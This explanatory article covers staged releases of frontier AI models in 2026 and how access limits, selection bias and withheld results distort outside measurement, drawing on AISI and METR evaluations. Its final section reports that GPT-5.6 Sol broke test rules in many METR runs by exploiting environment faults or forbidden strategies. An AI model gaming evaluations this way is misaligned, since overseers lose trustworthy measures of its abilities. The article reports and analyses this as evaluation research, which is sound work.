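# Staged rollouts, waitlists and trusted-tester tiers: what outsiders can measure when only some people can use a new AI model

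## What is a staged release, and who sees a new model first?

In a staged release, a developer opens a new AI model to successive groups of users instead of to everyone at once. These are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The first group is usually small, such as a few dozen companies or the members of a programme for security researchers. Other people get the model days or months later, though some get a version with parts missing and some never get it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, describes the standard form. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, lets in a small selection of businesses, watches for faults and then widens access. A fault found early does less harm than one found when everyone already has the model, and a developer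 that runs every copy itself can repair or withdraw them all.

The process normally ends in general availability, when any ordinary customer in the served countries can use the model. Until then, and often afterwards, people reach the model through an access tier, a group of users who share the same version, safeguards, usage allowance and price. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitors that make a model refuse or redirect certain requests. A trusted tester is a person or organisation that the developer, or a government, has approved to use a model before general availability or to have access beyond what the public gets. For example, a security team may keep using a version with looser safeguards long after the public has the ordinary one. A few trusted testers are early evaluators, outside bodies that get access to test the model rather than to use it as a product, but most are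 customers who use it for their own work.

Forecasters, governments and researchers would rather not take a developer's word for what a model can do, so they depend on outside measurement, which is any estimate of a model's abilities by people who do not work for its developer. During a staged release they work under partial observability, meaning they can examine the model only through some observers, tasks or settings and have to infer its abilities from that limited evidence. This situation is common. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, had not been able to try it. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) passed on OpenAI's own scores and those of two outside testing groups, and promised to write more after getting access.

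### What a developer can restrict

A model can be partly released, though people usually talk as if it is either out or not. Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* that a developer can control who uses a system, what they use it for, and when, where, why and how they use it. The launches of 2026 include examples of most of these controls.

OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for people who defend computer systems against attack. Individual applicants need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and OpenAI still decides each application on its merits. The company warns on its help page that no purchase or contract guarantees a place.

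A user's country of residence or citizenship can determine whether they get access, before they even apply. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

Timing is the restriction that most people notice. Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak, while ChatGPT's paid subscribers were only promised access "over the coming days". That was a short wait compared with other staged releases. But it annoyed enough subscribers that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and the company reset users' allowances as compensation, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*.

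Access also differs in how much customers can use a model and what they pay. Developers meter language models in tokens, short fragments of text. According to OpenAI's documentation page for programmers, *GPT-6 Astra*, customers on the lowest usage tier can send and receive one million tokens a minute, and those on the highest can send and receive forty million. Customers move up the tiers by using and spending more. Somebody on the lowest tier can run the same tests as a large customer, but a very large batch may take forty times as long. Prices also differ between models. Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, whereas Anthropic set prices of $25 and $125 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to a few dozen organisations in April.

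Differences in safeguards and settings are the easiest restrictions to overlook, because the model's name stays the same. Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. In November 2026, ordinary customers and Blue members both got Astra with standard safeguards, though Blue members got fewer refusals on several older or smaller models. Red members, all approved organisations, also got fewer refusals on Astra, but only once somebody switched the looser setting on. They alone could use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users its systems flag as high risk. In addition, any API user can choose among five levels of reasoning effort, which change how long the model works on a problem. Two people can therefore accurately report what "Astra" did with a hacking task after testing systems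 that behave very differently.

### From GPT-2 to gated previews

The practice got its name in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February, then the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company feared people would use the larger models for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, and wanted time to study each size before publishing the next. Meanwhile, four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied the model,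 some under a legal agreement and some through a secure interface to the larger sizes.

GPT-2's staged release was easier for outsiders to measure than most later ones because the whole public had the same access at each stage, while OpenAI held back the larger versions of the model. In May it also published text generated by all four sizes, including the two it had not yet released, so outsiders could study the largest model's output for months before they could run it. In most later staged releases, the first group gets the full model and the public gets nothing or only an announcement.

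That change came with hosting. In 2020, OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own machines instead of publishing it, and let approved users send requests over the internet. Developers who wanted access joined a waitlist. Image generators went the same way. DALL·E 2 opened in 2022 through a web page, first to people from another waitlist. Its application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, came seven months later. In Shevlane's theory of what the companies were doing, a trained model is both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. Publishing the file gives away both, but a developer that hosts the model can keep the file while letting people use the tool, limit what they do with it, and later withdraw their access. Shevlane called this structured access.

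In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) orders the release options from fully closed, through staged, hosted and API access, to downloadable and fully open. Staged release differs from the other five because it describes a change in access over time, so one staged release can pass through several of the other levels. A leak can also cut the stages short. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the model file, but somebody leaked the file 12 days after the hosted version opened.

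*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose a new model's first users. Part of the worry was that testers who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering. That concern has held up better than the plan. In 2026 developers still made most of the choices, and when another party took part, it was the US government.

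### The restricted launches of 2026

Three launches in 2026 put nearly all of these controls to use.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it from then | What remained closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic | Any public use, with no date set |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, each after meeting security requirements | Any public use |
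| 26 June | GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) | About 20 companies cleared with the US government | All other use |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | The public | Looser cyber safeguards |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Organisations in Daybreak, then paying customers over the following days | Advanced cyber work, except for a small group of testers |

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the public would not get access. The model could find flaws in widely used software and write the code to exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* described a "handpicked" group of technology and security companies that would use it to check their own systems, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners include Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got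 access. An even smaller group had used the model before any of them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said that this group's feedback had determined the form of the launch, and that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

The second group, in June, was about three times the size of the first and came from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how partners were selected. Each maintains code where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose whom to protect, but it produces an unusual sample of users, because anyone who learns about the model from these partners is hearing from people who run power grids, hospitals and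 operating systems.

OpenAI had meanwhile taken a different approach with the same kind of user, letting people apply to a programme it started in February called Trusted Access for Cyber, later renamed Daybreak. By April the company was speaking of thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with the most permissive model reserved for the top level of verification, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*.

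GPT-5.6 did not follow that pattern, because OpenAI did not choose the first group alone. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch to a small set of partners acceptable to the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Around 20 companies, which OpenAI did not name, got the model on 26 June. According to the company's account in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI published only a selection of test results with the preview and put off the fuller set until the general launch. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, then examined the model while OpenAI's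 engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the restricted release began.

OpenAI restricted Astra's features more than it restricted who could use the model. The company had slowed the release in August because of the model's hacking ability. Two days before the launch, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Paying customers still got Astra within days, but without its full use for advanced security work, which OpenAI opened to "a small group of alpha testers", with Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI notes that its published cyber results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the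 default configuration. Yet in November, Blue members still had the standard safeguards while OpenAI worked on giving them looser ones. So for more than two months, neither the public nor Blue members could check the official figures in the setting they described.

The two OpenAI launches show that how tightly a model is restricted is a poor guide to how strong it is. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, fell short of the Critical level, yet only about 20 companies had access for the first 13 days. Astra reached that level and became available to far more people much sooner.

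### Why developers hold models back

Companies most often give fear of misuse as their reason for staging a release. That reason has changed little since GPT-2, but the evidence for it has changed. In 2019 OpenAI monitored online forums and found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but hardly anyone doing it. By 2026 the worry was about models that had already found serious flaws in real software, and Anthropic held that no company it knew of yet had the safeguards needed for a general release of Mythos-level abilities.

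A closely related aim is to give defenders time. The same skill can be used to repair a flaw or to exploit it, so it matters who has the skill first. Graham expected other companies to have comparable models in 6 to 18 months; by June Anthropic's estimate was 6 to 12 months. A restricted launch gives defenders that time as a head start, but its value depends on how many of them have access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced tools, and about 200 had Mythos Preview after the June expansion. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI has conceded that limiting Astra also stops some businesses and agencies from doing legitimate repair work.

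A preview can also test a model's safeguards. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI warned the first users that filters might block or delay legitimate work, and said the preview was partly meant to find out how often this happened. This reason is believable, and it means that early users may get a model that refuses more often than the later public version.

Other motives are harder to establish. Companies sometimes acknowledge that computing capacity is limiting a release. OpenAI, for example, planned to offer Sol at very high speed on chips from Cerebras, at first only to select customers "as we expand capacity". Anthropic named safeguards as the obstacle to a wider release of Mythos Preview. Capacity may also have played a part, since the short customer list must have eased the load on Anthropic's machines. The model's input price was five times Sol's, but a high price alone proves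 little about a shortage of chips.

Developers may also restrict access for commercial advantage. Shevlane judged that OpenAI's approval system for GPT-3 was motivated partly by commercial interests as well as by safety, and Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property among the reasons for withholding parts of a system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners for Mythos Preview. Three of them, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, run the cloud platforms through which participants reach the model. They are also among the companies whose software most needs checking, so one would expect them to be included whether the motive was safety or commercial advantage. Some suspect that talk of danger also serves as advertising or lobbying. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, complained that Anthropic's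 chief executive had come to Washington and got everyone worried about a cyber weapon, though he added that there was some truth in it.

OpenAI accepted the government's request but objected to it in the same announcement. It did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders. OpenAI plainly had a product to sell, but its objection deserves to be taken seriously. If the aim is to strengthen defence, a list of 20 companies leaves out nearly all defenders. There was also no published rule from which a company could learn why it was on the list or off it. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who sees such improvised measures as "a backdoor licensing regime", and critics of the arrangement add that it offers no way to appeal. OpenAI was not objecting to staged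 release itself. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the company had thought it might need to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve customers one by one.

The administration argued that a model with what Axios' source called "Mythos-like" ability needed some assurance that its safeguards were adequate. Thirteen days is not a long time to ask for. The White House also denied that it had approved anything. In Axios' *Scoop* on the end of the restrictions, an official insisted that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models and that any testing is voluntary. That matches the executive order Trump had signed on 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened. Earlier the same month the Commerce Department had in effect forced a rival's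 models off the market, so a company that then received a polite request had reason to agree.

### Why the reason matters for measurement

Suppose five models would score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90 points on a fair test of hacking skill. If a chip shortage prevents the release of one of them at random, outsiders mainly lose some precision. They can still test the best model in four cases out of five, and the errors in their average score cancel out over many such shortages. Now suppose instead that developers withhold any model that scores above 80. The best public score is then 70 instead of 90, and the average is 55 instead of 62. Both figures will be too low every time a model is withheld for this reason. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the reason the data are missing is linked to what people are trying to measure.

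Anyone who charted Anthropic's progress in May 2026 from publicly available models was charting the Opus series, while about 50 organisations were using a stronger model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but this also kept its ordinary programming and prose out of public tests. Anthropic attributes the model's strength in security directly to its general ability to understand and modify complex software, so withholding a model that hacks well probably also means withholding one that programs well. OpenAI's handling of Astra left a smaller gap in the public record. Outsiders could soon test most of what Astra could do, and what they couldn't test was roughly limited to the one ability that OpenAI was worried about.

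When a company says it is holding back a model because of its hacking skill, outsiders learn something about that skill even without test scores. But the inference is only as reliable as the stated reason, and there are usually several reasons. With GPT-5.6, an outsider would have had to use press briefings and a blog post to separate OpenAI's own caution from the government's, and both from the model's actual ability. If a company were short of chips but spoke only of danger, the same public data would be missing, and readers would mistake the delay for a sign of a stronger model.

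## How can a view from only some users or tests mislead?

During a restricted launch, the first news about a model comes from a few people, such as a security team that found an old flaw or a programmer who finished a week's work in an afternoon. Their accounts can be honest and still mislead everyone else, partly because "how good is it?" has two meanings.

### The best result and the usual one

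Someone may want to know the most a model can do, or how well it does on average for ordinary users. To find the maximum, an expert draws out the model's best performance with good prompts, the right tools and plenty of computing, which researchers call elicitation. Ordinary users bring their own tasks and mostly leave the settings alone, and their average result can be far below the maximum.

Whether a model's best result or its average result matters more depends on the purpose. A government worried about cyberattacks should care most about the best result, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. So should a mathematician who can check proofs with software and discard the failures. A firm that wants a model to answer its customers' letters needs to know the average, because customers will receive the bad replies too.

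Suppose an approved tester reports that a model found a serious flaw in a web browser, and the browser's maker confirms it. This shows that the model can find such a flaw when that tester uses it. But it provides little evidence of how well the model performs on average, because the model might fail on the next 999 attempts, or might have succeeded only because an expert pointed it to the right file.

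Failures are weaker evidence. If ten testers each try a difficult hacking task once and all fail, the model may still have an ability that a patient attacker could use, because a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would fail all ten about 60% of the time. It may also do well on average for ordinary users, since most of them ask for easier things. And some testers may have failed because they wrote poor prompts or because safeguards blocked them. Ten failures would be much stronger evidence if the tasks were a random sample of everything users ask for. A model with a true success rate above 26% would then fail all ten less than 5% of the time.

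The same model can score very differently at different settings. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, builds reasoning puzzles that people find easy and AI models find hard. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 solved 41% of the puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. An earlier version, o3-preview, which was not the model later released to customers, scored 76% with limited computing and 88% once ARC Prize lifted the limits. These scores are old, but settings still affect results. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* calls accuracy scores reported alone "marketing, not science" because developers can buy extra accuracy with more computing, and argues that they should report the cost next to every score.

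For its newer test, ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize accepts results from two harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The other harness, adapted to each provider, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The standard harness makes models easier to compare, while the adapted one probably comes closer to a model's maximum score. Neither is sure to reach that maximum, if only because the leaderboard leaves out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run.

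### How much the missing cases could change

People who agree on what they want to measure may still have only part of the data. Score every case from 0 for failure to 1 for success. Suppose observers see a share *p* of the cases, with an average score of *m*. The unseen cases make up the remaining share, 1 − *p*. If every one of them is a failure, the overall mean is *pm*. If every one is a success, it is *pm* + (1 − *p*). So the truth must lie in this range:

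*pm* ≤ overall mean ≤ *pm* + (1 − *p*)

The width of the range is 1 − *p* for any value of *m*, so a higher score among the observed cases raises both ends without narrowing the range. Horowitz and Manski (1995) derived bounds of this kind for surveys in which some people do not answer.

In April 2025, ARC Prize tested o3 at high effort on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but got answers to only 37, of which 82% were correct. On that evidence alone, the score for all 100 puzzles could be anywhere from about 30%, if the 63 missing answers would all have been wrong, to about 93%, if they would all have been right.

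ARC Prize explains that this gap arose because its software used a type of request that waits for the whole answer, and these requests kept timing out when a model reasoned for a long time. No staged release was involved, but the arithmetic would be the same if a developer had shown outsiders 37 results and withheld the other 63.

If the 63 missing puzzles were no easier for o3 than the 37 it returned, it would have solved at most 82% of the missing ones too, which lowers the top of the range from 93% to 82%. ARC Prize had good reason to believe they were no easier. Early answers were right more often than late ones, and models running at lower effort had tended to fail on the puzzles o3 never returned. ARC Prize called the partial scores an upper bound at best and kept them off its leaderboard.

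It published complete scores around June 2025. The table shows them beside the partial scores for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, both at high effort. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the test.

| Model and test | Tasks returned | Score on those tasks | Possible range for the whole test | Later complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% | 30–93% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-1 | 29 of 100 | 89% | 26–97% | 58.7% |
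| o3, ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% | 1–88% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 120 | 18% | 2–92% | 6.1% |

All four complete scores fall inside the bounds. On ARC-AGI-1, the partial scores were too high by 21 and 30 points. The partial data also put o4-mini ahead on both tests, while the complete data put o3 slightly ahead on both. The assumption that missing tasks were no easier held in three of the four cases. It narrowly failed for o3 on ARC-AGI-2, but the difference matters little because a score of 6% on 15 tasks is about one correct answer.

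Another way to deal with missing answers is to count them as wrong, which gives the lower bound. ARC Prize did this for o3 at medium effort, which returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles and scored 53% on that basis. If it had solved all seven missing puzzles, it would have scored 60%. The rule is fair for judging a product, since a customer who gets no answer can't use one the model might have given. It is too harsh as an estimate of maximum ability, because it counts a dropped connection as a wrong answer.

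### Why many testers can be worse than a few

The same formula applies when the missing cases are people. If a developer opens a model to a hand-picked 2% of its eventual users, and they report that 80% of their tasks succeed, the success rate for all users could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%. If a researcher instead took one task from each of 400 randomly chosen users and found the same 80% success rate, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

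If the model eventually has a million users, the hand-picked group contains 20,000 people, fifty times as many as the random sample. The random sample is still far more useful because its members differ from other users only by chance, and statisticians can calculate the likely size of the resulting error. They can't do this for the error that comes from how a developer picks people.

It's fair to object that the bounds describe an absurd worst case, since nobody thinks that the other 98% of users fail every time. So how much selection does it take to do real damage? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average taken from part of a population:

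error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

*N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people observed, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies from person to person. The important term is *ρ*, the correlation between a person's outcome and whether that person is in the data. If 2% of users are observed, the square root, √((*N* − *n*)/*n*), is 7. If the true success rate is 50% and each user contributes one task, *σ* is 0.5. A *ρ* of only 0.086, which most researchers would call weak, is then enough for the hand-picked users to report a success rate of 80%, an error of 30 points.

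Meng found that even a tiny correlation between people's answers and whether those answers are recorded can ruin a very large survey. In data on the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between planning to vote for Donald Trump and having one's answer recorded was about −0.005, meaning his voters were very slightly less likely to be in the data. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share no better than a random sample of about 400. Collecting more answers in the same way makes people more confident in the estimate but does little to reduce its error.

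Results from only some users can mislead because of selection bias, which arises when the observed cases differ systematically from the others. Analysts can sometimes correct it. Suppose that 90% of early testers are programmers and 10% are teachers, but these proportions are reversed among eventual users. Programmers succeed on 90% of their tasks and teachers on 50%. The testers' average is then 86%, but an analyst who knows their occupations can weight each group by its share of eventual users and estimate 54% for the public.

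Reweighting by occupation works only if the teachers who got in do about as well with the model as the other teachers would. Statisticians then call the missing results "missing at random", even though the developer did not choose users at random. The term means that among people with the same recorded facts, here occupation, the chance of being missing is unrelated to the outcome. If the developer admitted only teachers who had been getting good results from its previous model, they would probably do better than other teachers with the new one too, and reweighting by occupation would not remove the difference. The results would then be "missing not at random", as they are when a developer withholds a model because it scores too well.

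An analyst can't tell from the testers' own results which situation applies, because the results that would settle it are missing. Horowitz and Manski conclude that, except in special cases, getting a single figure from such data requires untestable assumptions. Bounds can be calculated without assumptions, but Jiang and Ding (2018) point out in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* that these are often too wide to be informative, and look for extra information that would narrow them.

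It seems best to add assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows the range. If we assume that everyone outside the hand-picked 2% does no better than the people the developer chose, the top of the range drops from 99.6% to 80%, and the bottom stays at 1.6%. Even this modest assumption could be wrong, because early testers often have harder problems than other people. A team searching an operating system for flaws that experts have missed for decades may well fail more often than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

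### What an observer can learn from silence

The bounds allow an unseen result to be anything. But if a developer has seen the result and decided not to publish it, that decision is a clue to what it was. In 1981 two economists argued that the clue is so strong that nobody should be able to hide anything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 and know the seller has counted the apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty. A seller who understands this does best to give the true number, however low.

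To apply this argument to AI, suppose that the five models from the earlier example, with scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90, each belong to a different developer. The public assumes that any developer that doesn't publish its score has the average score of all those that don't. If nobody publishes, that average is 62, so the developers with 70 and 90 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 50, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The last two average 45, so the developer with 50 also publishes. The last developer may as well publish, since everybody can work out its score. Economists call this process unravelling.

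Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. Readers of launch announcements could reason the same way. Suppose a developer has run ten comparable tests and publishes only three scores, of 92, 88 and 85 out of 100. If readers assume nothing about why it chose those three, the average of all ten could be anywhere from 26.5 to 96.5. If the developer picked its best three, none of the others exceeds 85, so the average is at most 86. The same suspicion is warranted when a developer tries many variants of a model and publishes only the best one's score.

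Many results stay hidden in practice, so some of the argument's conditions must fail. Grossman assumes that buyers can check a claim afterwards at no cost. A staged release sometimes comes close to meeting this condition. Outsiders could start testing GPT-5.6 after only 13 days, and a developer that expects such tests has good reason not to exaggerate. But Anthropic set no date for opening Mythos Preview to the public, so most people could not expect to check its scores.

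Proving a score can also take engineers' time and computing, and may give rivals hints about how the model works. Suppose each of the five developers loses the equivalent of 25 points by publishing a believable score. The one with 90 still publishes, because it ends up with 65, compared with 55, the average of the other four, if it stays silent. The one with 70 would get 45 by publishing and 55 by staying silent, so it stays silent and the public underrates it by 15 points. If the loss were only 4 points, every developer down to the one with 50 would publish, just as before. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows more generally that full disclosure can still occur with some disclosure costs, contrary to what economists often say.

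Another condition is that observers know whether the developer has the information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledges that his model is an extreme case, in which the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. One answer is that they can pretend to have nothing to report. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling fails when a sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none.

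In the five-developer example, suppose there is an even chance that any developer has never run the test. Developers whose models would score 60, 70 or 90 publish if they have run it, while those that have run it and scored 40 or 50 stay silent. The public can no longer assume that a silent developer scored badly, because it may not have run the test. It should expect a silent developer's model to score about 57, the average across the untested models and the tested ones that scored poorly. Silence about a famous benchmark is therefore more suspicious than silence about an obscure one, since a large developer has almost certainly run the famous one.

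Once it is announced that outside evaluators have examined a model, everybody knows that results exist, so withholding them is more noticeable, but the announcement may still be uninformative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside AI companies, considers a scheme in which they would publish the purpose and dates of a review but none of its findings. Readers might take the review itself as a sign that all was well. The same paper mentions a contract clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. The developer's silence is a bad sign if it used such a clause after seeing the findings, but uninformative if both sides had agreed beforehand to publish nothing. Outsiders therefore need to know the terms to interpret that silence.

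Unravelling also depends on the public being suspicious of missing information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender could show a piece of information to a receiver or hide it. Senders showed good news and hid bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of information they weren't shown, at least until they had received feedback over repeated rounds. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and they adjusted how much they hid to match their predictions. Readers of a launch announcement get that kind of feedback only if somebody later runs the missing test.

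The condition that matters most for staged releases is that developers want to look as capable as possible. They usually do, but they may also have reason to keep a strong result secret. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye calls information proprietary if revealing it reduces the firm's future earnings. A very high hacking score might reduce earnings by bringing in regulators or by showing rivals that some method works. Audiences may also differ in what they want, so a score that attracts security companies could alarm a government. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses firms that are unsure what their audience prefers and find it safest to disclose nothing.

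Suppose the developer that scored 40 hides its score out of embarrassment and the developer that scored 90 hides its score out of caution, while the other three publish. The average of the two hidden scores is 65, which is wrong by 25 points for both developers. An observer who follows Grossman and assumes the worst will be right about the first and 50 points too low about the second. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for this in their theory by assuming that the cost of disclosure depends on the result and that outsiders cannot observe that cost. They also find that managers publish a good deal of bad news in their earnings forecasts, which should not happen if every firm faced the same fixed cost.

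Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview's hacking ability while withholding the model, so nobody had to guess whether that ability was high or low. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 was harder to interpret because it came with only some of the test results. For 13 days, outsiders could not tell whether a missing score was disappointing, alarming or not ready.

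## What do evaluators with early access find out?

Early evaluators, unlike early customers, run the same tests on one model after another, so readers can compare the results. Two of them published figures on the restricted models of 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. METR, a nonprofit, mainly measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete on its own. Their results were especially valuable for Mythos Preview because ordinary researchers could not test it.

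### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of hacking test in April 2026. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a target system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged about five runs per model and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each.

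These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

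With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true completion rate from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can try again, and if the true rate is 30%, five attempts give an 83% chance of finishing at least once. The average number of steps completed is a better basis for comparing models, because it also counts progress in attempts that stopped partway.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems under those conditions, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

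However, AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, while performance was still improving. That limit probably made the test too hard, so the result may understate what the model could do on the same network with more tokens, even though it may overstate what the model would do against a typical bank. AISI later retested a newer version.

Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. AISI warns that this doesn't show the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. This is a common problem with long chained tests, since evaluators can't see what a model could have done in later steps if it fails an early one.

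### METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview

METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model is likely to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and security, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times inside a harness. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

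*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is one half), and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

This method works well when the test includes many tasks shorter than the horizon and many longer ones. Suppose METR knew only that a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks. The model's horizon would be 16 hours if *β* is 1, about 10 hours if *β* is 1.5, and about 29 hours if *β* is 0.7. METR would need results on longer tasks, which the model often fails, to tell which steepness is right.

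METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and when it published the figure on 8 May, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview could do very long tasks, but not a reliable measure of how long those tasks could be.

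It also doesn't mean that the model could replace an employee for two days. METR times people who are new to the project, and they take longer than someone who knows the code. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier work.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its next early evaluation, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI's restricted preview and published its report on the day the preview began. This time the problem was that Sol broke the rules of the test in many runs, either by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbade. METR detected this more often with Sol than with any public model it had tested on the same harness.

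METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far outside the range that its tasks can measure. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

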